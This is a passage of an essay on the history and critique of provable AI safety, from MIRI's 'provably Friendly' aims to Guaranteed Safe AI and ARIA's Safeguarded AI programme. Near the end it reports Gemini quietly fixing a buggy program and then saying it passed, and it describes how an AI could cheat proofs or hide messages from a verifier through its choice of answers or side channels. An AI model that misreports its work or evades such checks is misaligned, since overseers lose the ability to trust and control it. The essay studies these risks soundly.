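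Progress since then has been slow. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that chooses in advance a plan covering every situation it might meet. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If results depend only on behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at once never has to trust a later version of itself. They also prove a result for an agent that decides case by case, but only by assuming that its separate decisions already fit together well. They describe their results as sketches and say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before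 they can offer significant practical advice.

These theorems also address a different danger from the one in Yudkowsky's arithmetic. They concern whether an agent would want to change itself, and they assume that any rewrite does exactly what the agent intended. An agent that doesn't want to change its goals could still change them by mistake.

Insisting on proof also has a drawback, which the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out in the same month as Yudkowsky's mailing-list comment. Dai (2005), in *mathematical reasoning*, discussed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that searches for provable improvements to its own way of making decisions. Its first version has to make assumptions about unsettled mathematical questions, and the program can't give up a wrong assumption until it has disproved it. People are more flexible, and Dai noted that cryptographers constantly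 rely on conjectures they can't prove.

### The dispute over "provably Friendly"

The best-known critic to describe MIRI's aim as provable safety was Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had once held the title of director of research there, when it was called the Singularity Institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) attributed to the institute the view that anyone who built advanced AI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably wipe out humanity. He was paraphrasing what he had heard and read from many people in and around the institute, and he complained that they rarely explained what "provably" meant. He had reason to take the idea seriously, because commenters on his blog had told him that creating an AI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially killing everybody.

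Muehlhauser responded to this kind of description in another footnote to his essay. He wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" and that he could not find Yudkowsky using that one. If Yudkowsky had used it, Muehlhauser thought, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure. A year later, on 16 October 2014, Muehlhauser added several passages by Yudkowsky that a reader had pointed out. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI", without explaining the phrase, and of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". The "only way I can see" passage dates from December 2008.

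Muehlhauser's denial was accurate, because none of these passages promises a proof that an AI will do no harm in the world. But the misunderstanding wasn't entirely the critics' fault, since Yudkowsky had used very similar words and MIRI's own slogan made a proof a condition of success.

### Objections and replies

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Theorems about computation apply to a physical computer only if current physics is correct, and physicists sometimes revise it. Nobody knew how to turn an everyday idea like Friendliness into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computation to be practical.

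In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky answered the point about physics by proposing to prove theorems about the AI's reasoning and leave out its surroundings. Ideally, one would prove that the AI updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but exact updating takes too much computation. He suggested that one could perhaps prove instead that the AI comes close and that no rewrite makes the approximation worse, then added, "You probably can't do that either." He still hoped to prove that each rewrite could be expected to improve the AI's reasoning without adding a new risk of error.

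Yudkowsky was less worried than Muehlhauser about stating the goal. He expected only a tenth of the work to go into getting the AI's basic goals right, including the rule by which it would learn what to value, and the other nine tenths into making sure those goals survived self-improvement. In his essay from the same month, Muehlhauser singles out specifying Friendliness as unusually hard. If he was right, proofs help least with the hardest part of the problem, since q in the table stays at 0.3 however good the proofs are.

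A commenter on LessWrong feared that proofs of Friendliness would fail, as security proofs often had. Asked why proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often, the commenter gave two reasons. People can test an algorithm and discard it if it doesn't work before anyone tries to prove it correct, and it is easier to define what makes an algorithm correct than what makes a cipher secure. To the commenter, Friendliness looked even worse than security in both respects.

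Goertzel also thought proofs were unnecessary. He wanted to build simple systems such as robot butlers and artificial toddlers, study how they behaved, develop a theory from the results, and only then decide whether to go further. This plan is sensible if AI improves gradually, but reckless if an early system might suddenly improve itself beyond human control. Goertzel thought such a jump was very unlikely before AI had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent person.

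The same disagreement appears in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a 2013 critique. It accepts that if a sudden takeoff were certain, work on a provably Friendly AI could be worthwhile even with a poor chance of success, but it argues that nobody knows whether takeoff will be sudden. It also argues that developers who don't care about Friendliness would probably build their AI first, and that even a proved design would need the same additional protections as an unproved one, because engineers would make compromises and mistakes when they implemented it.

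Yudkowsky replied that this kind of "heuristic" safety was much harder than it looked. People who thought their idea had a 40 per cent chance of working would never examine it closely enough to discover that the real chance was about zero. He again relied on the argument about repeated rewrites, which assumes the rapid self-improvement that his critics considered uncertain. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* reports that the institute hoped its researchers would get ahead in the race. Safety could not be added to a finished AI, so work on Friendliness would also settle basic questions of design. This hope has fared badly. In October 2013 Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning", and companies have since built very capable systems by machine learning without any theory of Friendliness. There was little left to argue about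 on additional protections, since Muehlhauser also said that engineers should combine proofs with statistical testing and backup hardware, as they do for a spacecraft.

The main disagreement in that conversation was over how much statistical testing could achieve. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that AI was too complicated for formal guarantees and that people should look for statistical ones. Yudkowsky said he trusted such a guarantee within its limits. If a thousand draws from a barrel have all been good, and the barrel doesn't change, the next will almost certainly be good too. But a superintelligent AI would have options that no earlier test had covered. He imagined an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, and it passes ten thousand tests, but once it is powerful enough, it manufactures smiley faces instead.

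Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, found this AI implausible. Steinhardt said the world changes all the time, so a system that coped so badly with change would never become very capable. Amodei called its model of the world "very brittle". Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they knew only how it had behaved so far. This is a strong reply, since an AI needs accurate beliefs to be competent but doesn't need good goals. But it supports looking inside the AI, and proof is only one way to do that. Yudkowsky was also content to let a Friendly AI use a well-understood vision system trained by statistical methods. He wanted more rigour in the parts that choose actions and control how the AI rewrites itself, much as in Muehlhauser's footnote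 about the top layer.

By 2014, people were asking why MIRI worked on proofs at all. A LessWrong commenter complained that MIRI intended to build a provably friendly AI but seemed to publish nothing about testing, containment or fail-safe mechanisms. Muehlhauser cited his essay and said he wished people would stop repeating the claim about provable friendliness. He explained that MIRI's researchers used logic because it let them build toy models that gave some insight into the problems of controlling an advanced AI, and that testing would require more knowledge of the eventual system than anyone had. A critic then accused MIRI of keeping the same research but changing the reason for it. The old reason, as the critic understood it, was that nobody could test or contain a self-improving AI, so it had to be provably right the first time. Muehlhauser asked where anyone at MIRI had said that.

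The accusation was partly unfair, because Yudkowsky had given both reasons a year earlier, when he presented the work on tiling agents. But the two reasons support different conclusions. If proofs are necessary because an AI runs a risk each time it rewrites itself, a Friendly AI will have to contain something like a theorem prover. Toy models could be worth studying even if the eventual AI contained nothing like one. Muehlhauser's 2014 defence of the research therefore did not depend on the claim that proofs are necessary.

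### MIRI after the essay

In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, from June 2015, Soares introduced himself as MIRI's new executive director and described MIRI's subject more broadly, as the "technical problems of long-term AI safety". People who followed or worked with MIRI disagree about its later plans. One recalls that in about 2016 MIRI stopped trying to design an AI that would pursue humanity's good on its own initiative. It aimed instead for a more limited AI that would accept correction and do just enough science and engineering to stabilise the world, so that people could solve the full problem later. MIRI also kept most of its research confidential for four or five years.

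Yudkowsky's standard for success changed a great deal. In 2013 he told Steinhardt that if a project could get to a 90 per cent chance of success, it could surely reach 99.99999 per cent with a little more effort. In 2022 he wrote that he was not asking for "provable" alignment or certainty. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cared what method anyone used to achieve this. That is hard to reconcile with the slogan, which ruled out every method except proof. He still thought, as he had in 2013, that getting any real chance of success was nearly the whole problem and that improving the odds from there would be fairly easy.

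Dai, who had argued against the institute's plan since 2004, returned to it in late 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He concedes that people in 2013 could not have known how hard the technical problem would be, but he thinks they had enough other reasons to reject the plan: it relied on MIRI's controversial philosophy, it would have given a small group power over the whole world, which most people would not have agreed to, and it encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

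His remaining argument, the one most relevant to proofs, is that a small team could never be confident it had found every hidden safety problem, even if the technical work were easy. A cautious team would therefore never have switched its AI on, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would have been reckless. If Muehlhauser's essay is right, even a finished proof would not have given MIRI that confidence.

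Some readers dispute that MIRI ever meant to build the AI itself. They remember a broader plan to do technical research, create a field of researchers and improve the judgment of people in power. But in October 2013 Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation was not dealing with the problem. He added that the work need not happen in MIRI's basement. Another commenter defended the plan as very bad but better than the alternatives, arguing that any other project to build superintelligent AI would have the same faults. Dai would rather pause or slow AI development. MIRI has moved in the same direction and, according to one commenter, now works for an international ban.

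## The same gaps in proposals for provably safe AI

The idea of provably safe AI came back in 2023, mostly through people outside MIRI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called it "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.) Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, trace their approach to their own earlier talks and writing. Neither they nor the larger group that followed them in 2024 presented their proposals as an answer to Muehlhauser's essay.

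### A new claim that proof is necessary

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful machines to be built so that they act only after checking a proof. A computer chip would run a program only if the program came with a machine-checkable proof that it met its specification. Drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA would have similar checks. If terrorists asked an AI to design a virus, the checks could stop them from designing it, making its DNA or spreading it by drone.

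People would write the specifications with help from AI. An untrusted AI could write the programs and the proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One existing proof checker is only 300 lines long. Most of the deployed programs would be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. A neural network would discover a useful method, and other tools would turn that method into code.

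Tegmark and Omohundro make a weaker and a stronger claim that this is the only path. The weaker claim is that only proofs can guarantee safety, which is nearly true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The stronger claim is that their approach is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. This is closer to MIRI's slogan, but Yudkowsky worried about a small risk repeated over many rewrites, whereas they worry about an attacker who searches for a flaw and may find the one input that fails even after a million successful tests.

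This is a good reason to want proofs wherever an attacker can choose the input. But the attacker can also search for mistakes in the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro think it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, yet someone who steals a password has valid credentials. They also write that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving a false theorem. The faults found in Lean's kernel with AI's help in 2026 show that this depends on the checker being correct.

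### What the completeness theorem shows

To support the stronger claim, Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem. They argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

The theorem concerns sets of axioms in standard (first-order) logic. A model of a set of axioms T is any mathematical structure in which all the axioms are true. Gödel showed that

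if a statement is true in every model of T, then T proves it.

So if T doesn't prove a statement, the statement is false in at least one model of T, but that model may not describe the machine.

In the lift example, suppose the engineer has an axiom that the motor is off whenever the door sensor reads "open", but none about whether the sensor works. She can't prove that the lift never moves with its doors open, because her axioms have a model in which the sensor sticks. If the sensor in her building never sticks, the lift is safe even though her axioms don't prove it. She could complete the proof by adding an axiom that the sensor always works, but she could find out whether that axiom is true only through inspection and experience.

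The argument does work for an idealised digital computer. With a finite memory and fixed rules, it has finitely many states, and in principle one could work out every state it can reach. If none of them is unsafe, that list is a proof. If there is no proof, some series of inputs leads to an unsafe state. This doesn't require Gödel's theorem, and it doesn't mean that anyone could find the proof. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The argument also doesn't cover real hardware that breaks the idealised computer's rules. In the attack known as Rowhammer, for example, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which those rules don't allow.

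Omohundro has since made a more careful claim. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he wrote that a complex system without a proof of safety is "very likely to be unsafe". The long history of software bugs supports this claim that complicated systems are rarely safe by luck. It is much weaker than the claim that every unproved system can be broken.

### Guaranteed safe AI

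Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought together seventeen researchers, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their scheme, a powerful AI doesn't act on the world directly. It proposes an action or a design, which goes ahead only if it passes a check. The check has three parts:

- a world model, which describes what would happen as a result of the AI's output;
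- a safety specification, which describes which results are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the output meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model, a footnote in Muehlhauser's essay, is here a separate component that outsiders can inspect and criticise.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a single exact model. Because people are hard to predict, they suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and requiring safety under all of them. A self-driving car might have to be safe whether a pedestrian stops, walks on or turns back. This avoids guessing what the pedestrian will do, but it can make the car too cautious. If the set includes pedestrians who may leap in front of the car at any moment, the car can meet the requirement only by staying parked.

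The model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the chance of a modelling error is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

This is Yudkowsky's formula for repeated rewrites. With ε = 0.001, it guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure. He relied on proofs to stop risks from adding up inside a computer chip, but the risks can add up again once a proof covers events outside the chip.

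One remedy is to verify only a short period at a time, watch for observations that contradict the model, and keep a simpler backup controller ready. In a version Ammann describes, the verifier doesn't have to prove that the main controller is safe in the long run, only that the backup could still rescue the system a couple of steps from now.

The specification gap is harder to reduce. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from none to one that covers everything people might want in every situation, though they don't require the last. Engineers could use narrower rules that deliberately forbid more than necessary, or check an action against several candidate specifications. Other AI systems could look for cases the rules handle badly, and the public could debate the rules. None of these methods shows that a specification is complete, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure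 of harm that works well in ordinary life may fail when a capable AI searches for ways around it.

The verifier might also prove only that there is at most a one per cent chance of a certain temperature exceeding a limit. "Guaranteed" is therefore a more modest term than it sounds. The paper says only that the approach "may be necessary", and recommends using it alongside testing and other methods.

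The scheme checks what the AI proposes, not the neural network that produced the proposal. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains why many verification researchers prefer this. It calls proofs about the network itself a "nonstarter" because, in one project, the work needed for a proof grew almost as the cube of the network's width, even for toy networks, so doubling the width would take nearly eight times the work. Muehlhauser wanted proofs about an AI's top control layer, but this scheme's proofs are about a gate outside the AI.

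### A worked example: screening DNA

Andrew Dickson published a long critique of both papers in 2024, and one of his main examples was DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would verify that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a cautious limit. Dickson objected that predicting what a new virus does to people would mean simulating whole human bodies for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

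Ammann replied that a safety check doesn't need to predict the course of an illness. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so the check could simulate each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and see whether any pair would let the virus in. If a virus made 10 proteins and there were 5,000 kinds on the cell surface, that would take 50,000 small simulations. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too, and Ammann accepts this drawback.

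The reply shows how a cautious model can replace an impossibly detailed one, and how the cautious one can fail. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a check that considered only proteins could miss them. And a sequence that codes for a poison can do harm without infecting anybody.

Omohundro's simpler answer was that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. That is much more practical, but in their 2023 paper they had written of designs that were "provably safe for humans".

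| Proposal | What the proof would show | What people would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro's original wording | The design is safe for humans | A model of human biology that nobody has |
| Ammann's check | The virus can't enter human cells | The model of cell entry, and the assumption that harm requires it |
| Omohundro's approved list | The machine makes only listed sequences | The board's judgment and the machine's hardware |

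The proof becomes easier down the table because it covers less of the biology. In the last row, a committee decides the hard question of what is safe.

### Dickson's other objections

Dickson's most general point was that a proof applies to a description, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be correct without being exact, for example if it specifies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Dickson's point therefore refutes the claim to certainty but leaves a guarantee that holds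 if the model is correct, much as Rabin's system is secure if factoring is hard.

Dickson also understood the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, a researcher who replied to him, pointed out that the 2024 paper requires only a measurable limit on the risk. Dickson answered that for the worst threats the limit would have to be extremely close to zero. He has a point, because a probabilistic guarantee may be too weak to be much use. If a DNA machine had a one-in-a-million chance of making a pathogen with each order, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one pathogen in a million orders.

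Another objection was that engineers could never collect enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson noted that a map of one millionth of a human brain had taken Google researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replied that only exact predictions need exact data. That is right, but the ranges in a cautious model must still be narrow enough to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

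Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, doubts that this is possible for interesting problems. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he describes the gaps between the property people want, the specification, the program and reality. Replying to Ammann, he called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and its supporters hadn't promised quick results.

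Dickson's objection about complexity is strongest where people are involved. Whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation depends on who reads it and what they do with it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. The objection rules out a guarantee for open-ended conversation, because nobody can write a model that is both true and useful. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but dangerous general AI to argue that they are needed. Ammann's best answer is that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do, even if nobody could prove anything about the AI.

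She also suggests limiting how much a dangerous AI can communicate. If the verifier accepts only a solution that is proved to be the only correct one, the AI can either give it or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 solutions would pass, its choice among them could carry about ten bits, perhaps part of a hidden message. A commenter noted that the AI could also send signals through the side channels that troubled cryptographers, such as how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

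Dickson's remaining objections are about timing and trust. He expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with models or specifications until it was already dangerous. Ammann expected AI assistants to help people write models much sooner. AI has since made proofs take less work, as lean-zip shows, but Dickson had already expected that.

He also asked how a buyer could know that her machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann proposed digital signatures and hardware that reveals tampering, but admitted that people would have to trust the hardware. A signature can show which design the manufacturer promised, but not what the factory built. Until somebody can check the machine itself, no proof about the design, however good, can guarantee anything about a particular machine.

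### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a practical test of these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first directed by David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help persuade the world to release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

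In November 2025 ARIA announced a change to the programme in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. General AI models had improved so fast that it no longer made sense to train specialised ones for the programme. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools that any AI could use to write and check formal models. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

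In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, where proofs have the best record. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including some on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. The difficulty was the cost of verification, which AI may reduce.

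So ARIA changed direction because of the pace of AI and the state of politics, not because an attempt at guaranteed safety had failed. The change also means ARIA is no longer testing the most ambitious claim, that gatekeepers can make powerful AI safe to use in general. Ammann's plan still lists Dickson's question about matching a proof to a machine among its open problems. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

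By July 2026, when he gave the interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple had turned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as a route to well-behaved AI. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5 per cent.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2013, the amount of work proofs required was a serious objection to MIRI's plan. AI-written proofs weaken that objection by reducing the work, and they make it realistic to verify much more ordinary software. They help less with getting the specification right. As Ammann puts it, when machines do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes the same division of labour, with the verifier checking the answer and people checking the question.

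Proofs that are easy to produce may even make a poor specification more dangerous. A human programmer who reads the lift specification from the engineer's example knows that the lift is supposed to carry passengers. An AI that searches for any program with a proof may return one that never moves the lift, since that program is the easiest to verify.

The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (January 2026) describes a real case of this kind. An early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, then reported that the program had passed. An AI asked for a proof could similarly prove something about a simpler program than the one people will use, define a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or add an assumption that makes the proof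 easy.

Several readers thought the warning was correct but too gloomy. One said Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort, not any fundamental difficulty, and pointed to the comparator tool as progress. Another objection was that programmers could write their software in Lean from the start, so nobody would have to translate it before proving things about it. This would remove one source of error, though the authors expect most people to keep using Python and TypeScript.

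In the most practical reply, one reader said he writes the main theorem statement with as little help from AI as possible, so that any mistakes in it are at least his own and not an AI's attempt to cheat. This works well when the statement is short and easy to understand, such as a theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A specification for an electricity grid would be far longer and would include a model of the grid, so readers could easily miss an error. The post was written by people working on AI-written proofs, who regard helping people to state and check what they want as one of the main tasks ahead.
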